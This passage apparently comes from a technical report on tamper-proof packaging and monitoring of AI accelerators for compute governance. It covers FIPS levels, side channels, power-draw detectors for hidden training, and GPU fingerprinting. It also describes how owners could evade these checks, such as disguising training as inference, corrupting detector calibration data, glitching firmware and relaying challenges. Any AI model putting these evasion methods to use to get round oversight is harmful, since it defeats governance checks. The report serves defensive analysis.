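The antifuses must be part of the working logic, because a voltage glitch might get past a single circuit that reads fuses at startup, as one did on Nvidia's Tegra X2. Intel's *Agilex 7 Device Security Manual* describes a simpler "self-kill" response that wipes the device and blows fuses to stop it from loading a configuration again, but lists it only as a planned feature. That response might have the same weakness if a single circuit reads its fuses at startup.

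A cheaper option is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into critical parts of the chip. Petrie and Aarne favour this for existing accelerators because it needs no change to the die. Raising a supply with 5 millifarads of capacitance from 0.8 to 2.4 volts takes only about 0.013 joules, plus whatever the chip draws meanwhile. But an attacker could disconnect capacitors outside the tamper boundary. The surge might also destroy the logic but leave a key stored in fuses readable, so the chip would have to erase its keys first.

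### Explosives and reactive materials

Destroying the silicon would also deal with the leftover fuses. Petrie and Aarne list a more experimental option, a layer of nanothermite, which reacts very quickly and gives off intense heat. Some military devices have memory chips in steel cans with a thermite charge, according to *Tamper Resistance*, and one American wartime cipher machine came with similar charges.

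In the talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025), Mehmet argues that destroying a chip gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization and could protect chips from the factory onwards. In tests on an Nvidia P100, conducted with licensed specialists, small commercial explosives pulverised the chip in some trials and left it intact in others. Mehmet says users would need permits to store and handle the devices, trained staff, shipping approval and a disposal procedure, but hopes that a sealed, certified unit could avoid most of these requirements.

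Even a certified explosive device would be hard to justify in a data centre. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 100 small explosions each year in rooms where technicians work. A government would also have good reason to refuse thousands of foreign-made explosive devices. Antifuses can stop the chip from working without the risk of explosion, and if the enclosure itself produces the key, there is no fused secret to destroy.

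### A battery inside the boundary

All of these responses except silence need power at the moment of the breach, and a package may spend weeks unpowered in crates and warehouses.

Makers of hardware security modules add batteries to keep tamper detection running without mains power. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* guarantees at least three years of this protection. IBM's 4769 has two lithium coin cells that power the memory holding its key. If they fail, the key disappears and the module is lost, as it would be after an attack. To replace the cells, a technician must first power the card through a USB cable. If each accelerator had such a battery and one replacement in a thousand went wrong, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 units, or about $3 million, each time its batteries were replaced.

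Cold during shipping can also set off the tamper alarm. IBM allows shipping only between −34 and 60 °C, but aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, according to *Tamper Resistance*, which also describes modules bought on eBay that were dead on arrival. Designers still need the cold alarm because below about −20 °C, static memory can keep its contents for several seconds after losing power, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Without it, an attacker could freeze the device, disconnect the battery and reach the memory before the key faded.

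The battery also limits what the sensors can measure. Two coin cells of this size hold roughly 1,900 milliampere-hours, which over three years allows an average current of

1,900 mAh / 26,280 h ≈ 0.07 mA

A simple check for broken tracks can run continuously on less than that. A precise reading of a whole lid takes 0.4 seconds and perhaps 50 milliamperes, so the battery could power one only about every five minutes, even if nothing else used it. An attacker who broke in just after one reading would have almost five minutes before the next.

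IBM warns against heating the cells above 100 °C, so they could not go through the soldering oven with the package. They would have to be mounted on the circuit board afterwards, either inside a larger boundary or connected to the package by a wire, with the key erased if that connection is lost. The package would therefore travel from the packaging plant to the board factory without active protection.

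### Checking at the next power-on

An enclosure that produces the key needs no battery, and any damage shows up when the device next starts. Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025), in *Glitter PUF*, built a version from cheap parts. They covered a circuit board in clear resin mixed with glitter and closed it in a light-tight box. A camera inside photographs the reflections, and the device derives its key from the photograph.

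The team put the prototype through 23 temperature cycles between −10 and 60 °C, then drilled holes from 0.1 to 3 mm wide. They report that even the 0.1 mm hole gave a wrong key, but also that a picture taken before drilling matched the reference about as poorly as one taken after that hole. The 0.1 mm hole may therefore have added nothing to the existing errors. In one of their settings, the sharp change came at about 1 mm.

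The design would not work over an accelerator, because the resin would trap the heat and the best photographs took 20 seconds or more. It might suit the coolest parts of a circuit board.

Deriving a key this way is slow, so Petrie and Aarne suggest pairing it with active sensors that respond in milliseconds. The passive check would then cover the weeks without power, and the sensors would cover the time when the accelerator is running.

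### Seals and strings sent separately

The third option is to let the recipient check for tampering. According to Thales' *Secure Transport Mode*, Luna 7 modules leave the factory locked and in a sealed bag. The module first generates a random 16-character string. It then computes a second string from the first, data about its firmware, settings and keys, and a secret number that never leaves the module. Thales emails both strings to the customer and sends the serial numbers of the module and the bag in a separate email.

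On arrival, the customer enters the first string, and the module repeats the calculation. If the result differs from the emailed second string, either someone mistyped the first string or something inside the module has changed. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* tells customers to start comparing part and serial numbers before they unpack.

This is cheap and would work for accelerators, but it protects only a recipient who wants to know about tampering. The customer can skip the check by entering any string, or release the module even after a mismatch, as a smuggler would. The calculation also covers only the module's internal state, so a listening device attached to a wire might not change the result.

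### One crate, opened and resealed

Suppose an intelligence service intercepts a crate of accelerator boards on its way to a data centre and holds it for ten days. The service lifts the lid of one package, attaches a transmitter to a signal wire, glues the lid back and sends the crate on. The buyer is honest and switches the board on two weeks later.

| Design | During the ten days | On arrival | First start with genuine firmware | If genuine firmware never runs |
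|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor mesh without a battery | Nothing | Nothing | The chip raises an alarm if the mesh differs from its stored fingerprint | Nobody learns anything |
| Sensor mesh with a battery | The chip erases its key | Nothing, unless the buyer tests the board | Attestation fails, and the buyer and verifier notice | The key is gone, but nobody learns of it |
| Key-producing lid | Nothing, because no key exists | Nothing | The lid gives a wrong key, and the buyer and verifier notice | The opened lid cannot give the key, but nobody learns of it |
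| Seal and serial numbers | The seal breaks | The buyer notices, if the seal is good and someone looks | Nothing further | Nobody learns, unless someone inspects the package |
| Register with a deadline for the first report | Nothing | Nothing | A signed report arrives, or fails to | The register's keeper learns when the deadline passes |

The battery-powered design is the only one that reacts during the ten days, but a board in a crate has no network connection, so it can't report tampering until someone switches it on. Even then, the buyer cannot tell whether the cause was an attack, a cold aircraft hold or a flat battery. A key-producing lid is less likely to fail in the cold, but its error correction might hide the changes left by a careful repair, and then the buyer would learn nothing.

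The last column describes a stolen package, or one whose thief has replaced the firmware. In both cases, only the register can raise an alarm. The maker would list each serial number with a date by which the package must send its first signed report. If that date were 60 days after shipping, a smuggler would have a head start of up to 60 days. The register would show which packages were missing but not where they were.

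A thief could also power the board with the lid still shut and use a voltage glitch to start altered firmware. The intact lid would then produce its key for the thief, who could open the package afterwards. Tying the key to a hash of the firmware, as Buhren and Krachenfels proposed for AMD's processors, would block this attack as long as the boot code computed the hash correctly.

An owner could tamper with packages in secret by calling them spares, which have a legitimate reason not to report to the register. If 2 per cent of a 100,000-unit fleet were spares, this would apply to 2,000 packages. An inspector could require the owner to start each spare every three months. With a key-producing lid, each start would also test for damage since the previous one.

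### Who can set it off, and who can undo it

In existing products, the owner usually controls the response. Microchip's *Tamper Response* and Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describe devices that let the customer's own logic trigger a tamper response, and AMD provides a software command to trigger one. The owner of an older IBM card can permanently wipe it before disposal, according to IBM's *Disabling the cryptographic coprocessor on a type 4764 card*.

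That control is useful to a bank but awkward for a regulator. If an accelerator stored the record of its past work, an owner who had broken a rule could destroy the record by triggering the tamper response, then blame a faulty sensor. The accelerator should therefore send out signed records regularly, so that erasure would lose only the latest ones.

Another risk of a software command is that a hacker who gained control of the servers could send it to every accelerator in a building. If the response were permanent and each accelerator cost $30,000, losing 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion. The circuit in the flexHEG design accepts no remote trigger, which is the right choice for any irreversible response.

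An intruder could also commit sabotage without sending a command, for example by chilling the coolant or disturbing the power supply to the whole hall. Thales warns that in rare cases static electricity from handling can set off a module's tamper response, which deletes everything stored in it. Readings that someone can change from a distance should therefore trigger only a lockdown or restart. Cut tracks can justify erasing keys because cutting them requires working on the package itself.

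Petrie and Aarne propose several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot defeat it at a single point. This also makes sabotage easier and false alarms more likely. If each of ten sensors had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the package would have about a 1 per cent chance of one. If the sensors' errors were independent, requiring two out of three to agree would cut the chance to about 3 in a million. However, an attacker would then have to disable only two of the three to prevent the response.

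When one die detects tampering, it can also trigger a response in the other dies in the package. In AMD's multi-die FPGAs, a die that detects tampering alerts the others over dedicated lines, and each then locks down, according to AMD's *SSI Devices Secure Lockdown* (2025). The Versal HBM is the existing product closest to an accelerator package, and All About Circuits describes it as replacing one of three logic dies with high-bandwidth memory. Shared alarms stop an attacker from working on one die while the others keep running, but a malicious chiplet could use the same lines to shut down the other dies.

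IBM offers no way to recover a 4769 after it detects tampering, while Thales lets customers reset a module to its factory state and set it up again. Owners of $30,000 accelerators would want a reset too, particularly after a false alarm. But installing a new key in a package that someone had opened would let altered hardware pass as genuine. The manufacturer would therefore have to examine the package and compare its lid with the factory measurements before issuing a new key. Under a treaty, both sides would probably want a say in whether to issue it.

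## What do the FIPS 140-3 security levels require of such a package?

A buyer needs an outsider to check that tamper protection works. For devices that hold cryptographic keys, the usual check is FIPS 140, a US government standard that dates from 1994. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run its certification programme. A manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test its product, and the programme reviews the report before issuing a certificate. The current version, FIPS 140-3 (NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, 2019), takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

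Each certificate covers a cryptographic module. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) defines this as the hardware, with its software or firmware, that carries out security functions inside an explicitly defined perimeter, the cryptographic boundary. The manufacturer declares this boundary, which can enclose a whole server or a small part of a die. NIST does not let vendors claim that modules with different boundaries have equivalent physical security. A certificate for an accelerator's security processor therefore does not cover the package around it.

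Physical security is one of eleven areas in which a module receives a level from 1 to 4, and its overall level is the lowest of the eleven. The most detailed public text on physical security is NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired. According to atsec, a company that tests products against the standard, ISO aimed in 2008 to keep its own revision as close as possible to NIST's, so the draft is a good guide to the current rules, though not identical to them.

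### One chip or many?

The draft sorts hardware into three physical forms. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smart card. A multiple-chip embedded module, such as an expansion card, consists of connected chips inside a product that may itself be unprotected. In a multiple-chip standalone module, such as an encrypting router, protection covers the entire enclosure.

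An accelerator package with 2.5D integration best fits the multiple-chip embedded form, because it joins several dies and sits on an unprotected board. A sealed server or rack would count as multiple-chip standalone.

A manufacturer could also declare only the security processor as the module. The programme accepts modules that fill part of a chip, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* includes a submission type called "Port Sub Chip". The choice matters most at Level 4, where an embedded module needs an envelope that detects a breach and erases the keys, while a single chip needs only a hard, opaque coating that would probably ruin the chip if someone peeled it off or dissolved it. The smaller module could meet the Level 4 physical requirements without a sensor mesh, and the HBM would lie outside its boundary.

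### The four levels, applied to an accelerator

| Level | Main physical requirements for an embedded module | Accelerator package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coat | Should pass today |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows tampering, and locks or seals on any removable cover | Can probably pass today |
| 3 | Hard, opaque potting, or an enclosure that probably destroys the module if forced | Needs a harder covering over the dies |
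| 4 | A monitored envelope that triggers immediate erasure, and protection against induced faults | Needs sensors on every side and a way to power them |

At Level 2, NIST defines opacity by visible light, with wavelengths from 400 to 750 nanometres. Silicon blocks visible light, so the bare back of a compute die could meet the rule. Krachenfels and colleagues read keys through silicon with lasers at 1,064 and 1,300 nanometres, which the rule does not cover. A package can therefore meet the opacity requirement and still let these lasers through.

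Level 3 does not always require sensors. If a module has doors, removable covers or an access point for maintenance, a circuit must erase the keys as soon as someone opens one. A lid glued on for the life of the package arguably counts as none of these. Instead of using sensors, the manufacturer could then cover the chips in hard resin, or attach the lid so firmly that forcing it off would probably break the device.

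Cooling makes both options difficult. Resin over the dies would trap heat. The filler between a die and its lid is usually soft, so only the glue around the rim holds the lid firmly, and an attacker who cuts the glue might lift the lid without harming the silicon. An opaque coating a few micrometres thick would make the dies only a degree or two hotter, but it would have to be hard enough for a testing laboratory to accept.

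Maintenance raises a similar problem. If the module has a defined maintenance access point, opening it must erase all unprotected keys. Placing the boundary underneath the cold plate, rather than around it, would let technicians clean the plate without triggering this erasure.

#### What Level 4 adds

The draft's first example of a Level 4 envelope is a flexible circuit on Mylar, a polyester film, with a winding pattern of conductors. Mylar conducts heat about as poorly as polyimide, so placing the film directly over the B200's dies would overheat them. The draft also gives the example of a rigid, brittle circuit, which suits an accelerator much better because it could be a ceramic plate with tracks built into the lid.

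The envelope must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving "to an extent sufficient for accessing or modifying the internal components". The draft gives no minimum hole size, so the laboratory must judge what is sufficient. If it considers drilling up through one of the substrate's power connections a realistic attack, it could reject a package even if the lid is perfect.

Powering the response circuit is another obstacle. The circuit must keep working for as long as the module contains critical security parameters, the standard's name for keys, passwords and similar secrets. An accelerator with an attestation key in its fuses always contains such a secret, so it would need a battery from the time the factory wrote the key.

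A key-producing lid avoids the battery, but it may not satisfy the draft. At Level 4, the module must be able to erase all critical parameters, including encrypted ones. An attestation key encrypted under the lid's key would stay in the package with the power off, when no circuit is running to erase it. An evaluator might accept that the ciphertext is useless once the lid is broken, but a strict reading counts against the design.

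Level 4 also covers abnormal voltage and temperature. In the draft, a manufacturer can fit circuits that measure both continuously and shut the module down or erase its keys when either leaves its normal range. Alternatively, it can have the module tested between −100 and 200 °C, with the test ending as soon as the module shuts down, erases its keys or fails. The final standard is stricter. It requires either the circuits or the testing at Level 3, and the circuits at Level 4. Accelerators already shut down when they overheat, and the rules accept a shutdown, so a data centre need not lose its keys when a pump fails. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists new guidance on environmental testing from 20 November.

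The voltage test matters less for an accelerator than it seems, because the draft has the laboratory raise and lower the supply voltage gradually, while the attacks on AMD's and Nvidia's security processors used brief dips. A separate one-sentence rule at Level 4 requires protection from induced faults but doesn't specify a test. Glitch detectors would be the obvious way to meet it, though the laboratory would again decide how many faults they must catch.

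The draft also requires single-chip modules to protect against attacks that only observe the module, such as measuring its power draw. This protection is optional for other modules, so a manufacturer could skip it by declaring its whole package an embedded module.

### Which accelerators have certificates?

*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, a consultancy that guides companies through validation, reports that Nvidia's H100 reached Level 2 under FIPS 140-3, with certificate 5446. The programme probably issued the certificate between 28 July and 5 August 2026, because atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* gives those dates for certificates 5445 and 5461. The H100 had been on the list of modules under test since 22 February 2024, according to *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* on sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates. The process took about 29 months from that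 date, and Nvidia was already selling the B200 by the end of it.

Corsec does not state the module's boundary or its physical level. The physical level must be at least 2, since the overall level cannot exceed it. It could be higher, as it seems to be for an Apple module under test that sec-certs lists as "SL2/PH3", apparently meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. However, the physical requirements at Level 2 do not require a GPU to detect an intrusion or respond to one.

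Other certificates cover hardware that sits beside accelerators:

| Module | Where it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor | "Turin" server processors | Certificate 5085, October 2025 |
| Nvidia Vera PSC | The central processor paired with Rubin GPUs | Under review since 16 September 2026 |
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | Amazon's server cards | Final stage on 5 June 2026 |
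| Intel FNIC Control Plane | Apparently a network card | Final stage on 14 May 2026 |

The AMD entry comes from a NIST (2025) list. The others come from the sec-certs site, which has a *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Vera and matching pages for Amazon and Intel. Judging by their names, most of these modules are small security engines, which are far easier to certify than the chips around them. No certificate appears to cover AMD's MI300 or Google's TPUs.

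### Level 4 products run cool

Most devices that have reached Level 4 are security modules. IBM's 4758 reached it under the first version of the standard, and the later 4769 under FIPS 140-2. The 4769 plugs into a PCIe slot, which supplies at most 75 watts, one sixteenth of what a B200 gives off. The H100 draws up to 700 watts in its server version and 300 to 350 watts as a plug-in card, according to a copy of Nvidia's datasheet.

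The Level 4 claim for Private Machines' server is disputed. A complete server can give off hundreds of watts, so a confirmed certificate would show that a monitored envelope can enclose hardware that produces that much heat. It would be weak evidence that the same is possible for a package, where the heat leaves through an area thousands of times smaller.

NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which buyers could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems, after which all FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a "Historical" list. The modules keep working, but US federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases, as Jeremy Allison of the software company CIQ explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. A Level 4 certificate earned under FIPS 140-2 therefore no longer helps a vendor win new federal business, as Gervis (2025) warned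 in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*. Some makers of security modules have already moved to FIPS 140-3, including Utimaco, which announced a Level 3 certificate in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*.

### What a level leaves out

A FIPS level shows that a product met a list of requirements. It does not measure how much an attack would cost, although NIST describes the main goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than it could yield. NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries and does not mention states. It also warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure, as software attacks on IBM's 4758, which had Level 4 hardware, showed.

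The standard also protects less than an AI regulator would want. Its erasure rules cover critical security parameters, which are secrets whose exposure would compromise the module itself. Model weights are data the module handles, so the rules would not normally apply to them, even at Level 4. A licence check is somewhat better protected, because the draft requires all hardware and firmware inside the boundary to be protected. But the required response to a breach is to erase keys, which would not stop the accelerator from computing.

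### Scoring the attack instead

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, rates how hard an attack is. The vendor states what its product should resist, and evaluators look for attacks and score each one on the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to the product it requires. Nvidia has had software for cars evaluated this way, and sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists a Dutch-scheme certificate that includes AVA_VAN.3, the third of five grades of vulnerability testing.

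The table scores two attacks with the general points scale from the scheme's evaluation manual. The times and skills are rough judgements.

| Factor | Voltage attack on AMD's security processor | Reading a B200's key with a laser |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop | Up to two months: 7 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | One kind of expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
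| Access to the device | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

To earn AVA_VAN.3, a product must resist attacks rated up to 13 points, so one vulnerable to the voltage attack would narrowly fail. The highest grade, AVA_VAN.5, covers attacks up to 24 points, so an accelerator could hold it even if the laser attack can extract its key.

The top of the scale is therefore below what a determined state can do. More than six months of work by several kinds of experts scores 27 points before counting equipment such as a microscope. An owner's unlimited access also adds nothing to the difficulty, whereas the rules for smart cards assume that an attacker may struggle to get enough samples.

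Scoring is still the better starting point for a regulator, because it gives a number to compare with an attacker's resources. The smart card version is particularly useful because it scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The score for repeating an attack matters most against smugglers and states that want to unlock a whole cluster, while the score for finding one matters most against a state that wants a single shared secret.

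Scoring relies more on evaluators' judgement than checking a list of requirements does, and evaluators who have never attacked a 5-nanometre chip may guess badly. A regulator could use the FIPS requirements as a minimum, then pay a laboratory to attack the package and report the hours, equipment and destroyed devices its easiest successful attack required. The laboratory could start from the survey of physical attacks in ISO/IEC (2015), which ranges from attacks needing minimal skill to those needing trained people and considerable resources.

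Governments that distrust each other would also have to agree on who runs the tests. ISO/IEC notes that conformity with its standard does not mean different authorities will accept each other's products. The US and Canada, which run the FIPS programme, would be on the same side of most AI treaties with China.

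## What stays exposed once the package is sealed?

Even if nobody can open the package without losing its keys, it still exchanges data with other chips, loads firmware, draws power, and gives off heat and radio waves. Anyone with access to the circuit board can observe or disturb these without touching the seal.

### Links that leave the package

The bandwidths in the table are per GPU, with both directions added together. They come from Nvidia's article introducing the Rubin platform.

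| Link | Blackwell | Rubin | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s | Blackwell: up to eight GPUs; Rubin: all 72 in the rack |
| NVLink-C2C, to the central processor | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Rubin; Blackwell's partner processor, Grace, lacks confidential computing |
| PCIe, to the host and other devices | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s | Both, in confidential-computing mode |
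| Network, to other racks | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s | Rubin's network card can encrypt |

Nvidia's documents give different bandwidths for NVLink on Rubin. The product page, which is probably newer because it describes the rack as in full production, lists 3,000 gigabytes a second per GPU.

Nvidia says it leaves NVLink unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode of the H100 and H200 for performance reasons. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, one respondent concedes that a physical attack could expose this traffic but adds that instruments for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to obtain. That difficulty might stop a thief but probably wouldn't stop a state.

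Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits, but the software to use them came later. In another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports that NVLink disappeared when he ran eight GPUs in confidential mode, and a respondent promises support in a later release. Nvidia now lists the feature for the B200 and claims that inference runs at up to 98 per cent of its normal speed.

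These protections work only if the operator turns them on. In confidential mode, GPUs of the H100's generation block the host from most of their registers and from all protected memory, according to ACM Queue. Outside that mode, Petrie and Aarne note, Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM directly. A card in a PCIe slot could then copy model weights through the package's own pins without triggering a tamper sensor. A verifier therefore needs the attestation to show which mode the GPU is in.

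The mode is proprietary and hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tests whether data stays protected on different paths between the processor and the GPU. The findings were reported to Nvidia.

With Rubin, data may also leave the package for memory modules in sockets on the board, because software can treat the GPU's HBM and the central processor's memory as one pool. Nvidia's list of the rack's protections includes the links but not these modules. The central processor presumably encrypts what it writes to them, but TEE.fail defeated that kind of protection on Intel and AMD servers.

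### What encrypted traffic still gives away

Encryption hides a message's content, and authenticated encryption also lets the receiver detect any change to it. Neither by itself hides when the message is sent, how long it is or where it goes. PCIe's encryption, for example, normally leaves each packet's address and length readable.

Those details can be informative during training. Suppose eight GPUs each hold a copy of a model with 20 billion parameters. After every step, they average their corrections to the model, which take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In a common method, each GPU sends

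B = 2 × S × (N − 1) / N

where *S* is the size of the corrections and *N* the number of GPUs. This comes to 70 gigabytes. An eavesdropper who counts 70 gigabytes of ciphertext between two pauses can work backwards to the size of the model. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, because Rubin's switches can do part of the averaging and cut this traffic by up to half.

The regular timing of such bursts would also suggest that the GPUs are training a model rather than answering users' questions. To hide this pattern, a designer could send dummy messages in the gaps, but they would use energy and take up bandwidth that real traffic needs.

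### Recognising training from the supply current

Power use is harder to disguise because every operation consumes power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The coil is a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire without cutting the wire. They sampled the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings.

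The main dataset has 930 recordings. It covers 17 open-weight language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computation. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

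Training is recognisable mainly by the step in which the GPU updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the current is quieter than during the calculations before it. Most of the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz.

The team made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The team tested the detector on each disguise after fitting it to recordings of the others but not that one. It still identified at least 99 per cent of the training recordings for three of the four.

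The hardest case was diluted LoRA, in which the team hid short training updates among long stretches of inference. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only a small set of added parameters. The detector caught 48 to 88 per cent of these recordings. An extra rule based on the brief dip in current during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

All of this was on a single GPU, and the researchers tried only four disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) independently tested their two published detectors on recordings of a much smaller model running on the same type of GPU, an H200. The detector trained without disguises missed a run in which training shared the GPU with inference. The one trained with disguises caught that run, but it also classified every recording of prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, as training.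 The 97 per cent figure therefore does not carry over to workloads that the detector was not trained on.

Kimpson instead records only the work the owner has declared and flags everything else. He built his detector from recordings of inference and an idle GPU. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was inference, so the false alarm rate under load could be several an hour.

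An owner can corrupt the recordings that the detector learns from. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to them made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely, with no sign that it was failing. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and later run some concealed training of their own to check that the detector still reacts.

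### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Classifying a workload is easier than measuring it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden computation a meter could miss if the owner is trying to deceive it. They write the power as

P = r × F + P₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation, and *P₀* the power that everything else uses. The meter shows only *P*, while the owner controls the rest. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and where they are stored, so an owner can do the declared work cheaply and spend the spare energy on something else. The most hidden work that this leaves room for is

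C_hidden = ((r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE₀) / r_hidden

Here *r_high* and *r_low* are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of the declared operations, *r_hidden* is the lowest energy use of a hidden operation, and *ΔE₀* is the uncertainty about the overhead energy. The hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times everything the GPU could have computed in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule that the team designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 0.059 times capacity in the most restrictive case. A meter therefore does little to enforce a cap on total computation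 unless the owner also submits to other checks.

An inspector would also want a meter close to each GPU. Rubin's racks store about six times as much energy as the previous generation's to smooth out sudden changes in demand, so a meter on the cable into the rack would record a flattened signal.

### Heat, radio waves and the spy

Heat leaks the same information more slowly. A half-kilogram copper cold plate takes about 190 joules to warm by one degree. If its thermal resistance is 0.02 °C per watt, its temperature takes roughly four seconds to follow a change in power, which blurs the faster steps of training. A thermal camera or coolant sensor could still show whether a GPU is busy.

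Radio and magnetic emissions are faster. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from a GPU's physical emissions. A 2 mm copper lid would absorb almost all of a magnetic signal at one megahertz but let through around 40 per cent at one kilohertz. It would also not stop the power cables from carrying the same variations outside the package.

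An inspector and a spy would use much the same equipment. Filtering the power supply inside the package would hinder the spy but could also remove the signal that identifies training. A compromise may be possible, because Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one in every 256 samples, or about 39,000 a second. An inspector's probe could record at that rate, which would leave out the finer detail that a spy might need to reconstruct a model, though nobody appears to have tested this.

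### Failures that no seal can prevent

A signature shows who approved the firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws. If a flaw lets an owner skip a licence check, the owner can exploit it through the ordinary data connection, with the seal intact. The manufacturer can issue a corrected version, but an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install it. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a chip refuses firmware older than a version number in its secure memory. This doesn't help if the chip never receives the update that raises the number. FlexHEG's expiring rules would solve this problem, but they would also stop honest owners whose update arrives late.

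A stolen signing key is worse. Whoever holds the manufacturer's firmware key can write firmware that every chip of that model accepts, without any fault injection. The flexHEG design lets the parties require several approvals for each update. Suppose each approver's key has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year. If three of five approvers must sign, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about

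10 × 0.02³ = 0.008 per cent

Assuming independence is optimistic, because one intelligence service might target all five. The keys behind Nvidia's attestation certificates need similar protection, since a thief who had them could sign certificates for GPUs that do not exist.

A genuine GPU running approved firmware can also do forbidden work. Attestation can confirm the hardware and firmware, but training a dangerous model uses the same matrix multiplications as training a harmless one. Koopmanschap and Barten would put every AI accelerator in a facility with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If doubt remained, the operator would have to switch the hardware off and let inspectors verify that it stayed off. This approach relies much less on the package, but costs more as the number of facilities grows.

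Finally, an attacker can feed the chip false information. A sealed package receives the time, its neighbours' identity and the contents of other memory only through its pins. If a 90-day licence is timed by a counter that runs on the board's clock, slowing that clock by 10 per cent makes the licence last 100 days. A licence limited by the number of operations, as in Petrie's off-switch, avoids this. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify data that a monitor reads over PCIe. Encrypted links protect against this only if both ends authenticate each other and the verifier has a record of which devices belong together, as the forged attestations in TEE.fail showed.

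### A fingerprint as well as a key

If someone copies a GPU's attestation key, a decoy can use it to answer location checks after the GPU has moved. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying the GPU by its manufacturing variations rather than by a key. Happel works for the enclosure startup TamperSec, but the method needs no enclosure and no change to the chip.

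One way to identify an individual GPU is to run a program that makes its processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A random number, the seed, decides which threads race and how long each waits, so every seed gives a different pattern. The manufacturer would record each GPU's patterns for many seeds before sale. Later, a server would send the GPU one of those seeds and compare the reply with the record.

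The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent. They have not yet shown that the patterns survive ageing, transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that the patterns can distinguish thousands of GPUs.

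A bigger problem is that a decoy in Kuala Lumpur could pass the seed to the real GPU in Shenzhen and return its answer. The round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, or 0.6 per cent of the roughly 2.9 seconds each run takes. If the owner had sped up the GPU by 1 per cent, the reply would arrive no later than expected. A 5 per cent speedup would cover a round trip to almost anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking could create such a margin.

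The method therefore shows that the GPU still exists and answers, but gives little evidence of where it is. This is still useful against smugglers, who would have to keep every GPU they sold connected to their decoy and available whenever a challenge came. Registering enough seeds for one challenge a day over five years would occupy a GPU for about 12 hours, with eight runs of each of the 1,825 seeds. The fingerprint might also survive an attack on the package, since someone could alter the licence logic without changing the order in which the processing units reach the counter.

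### What a larger enclosure adds

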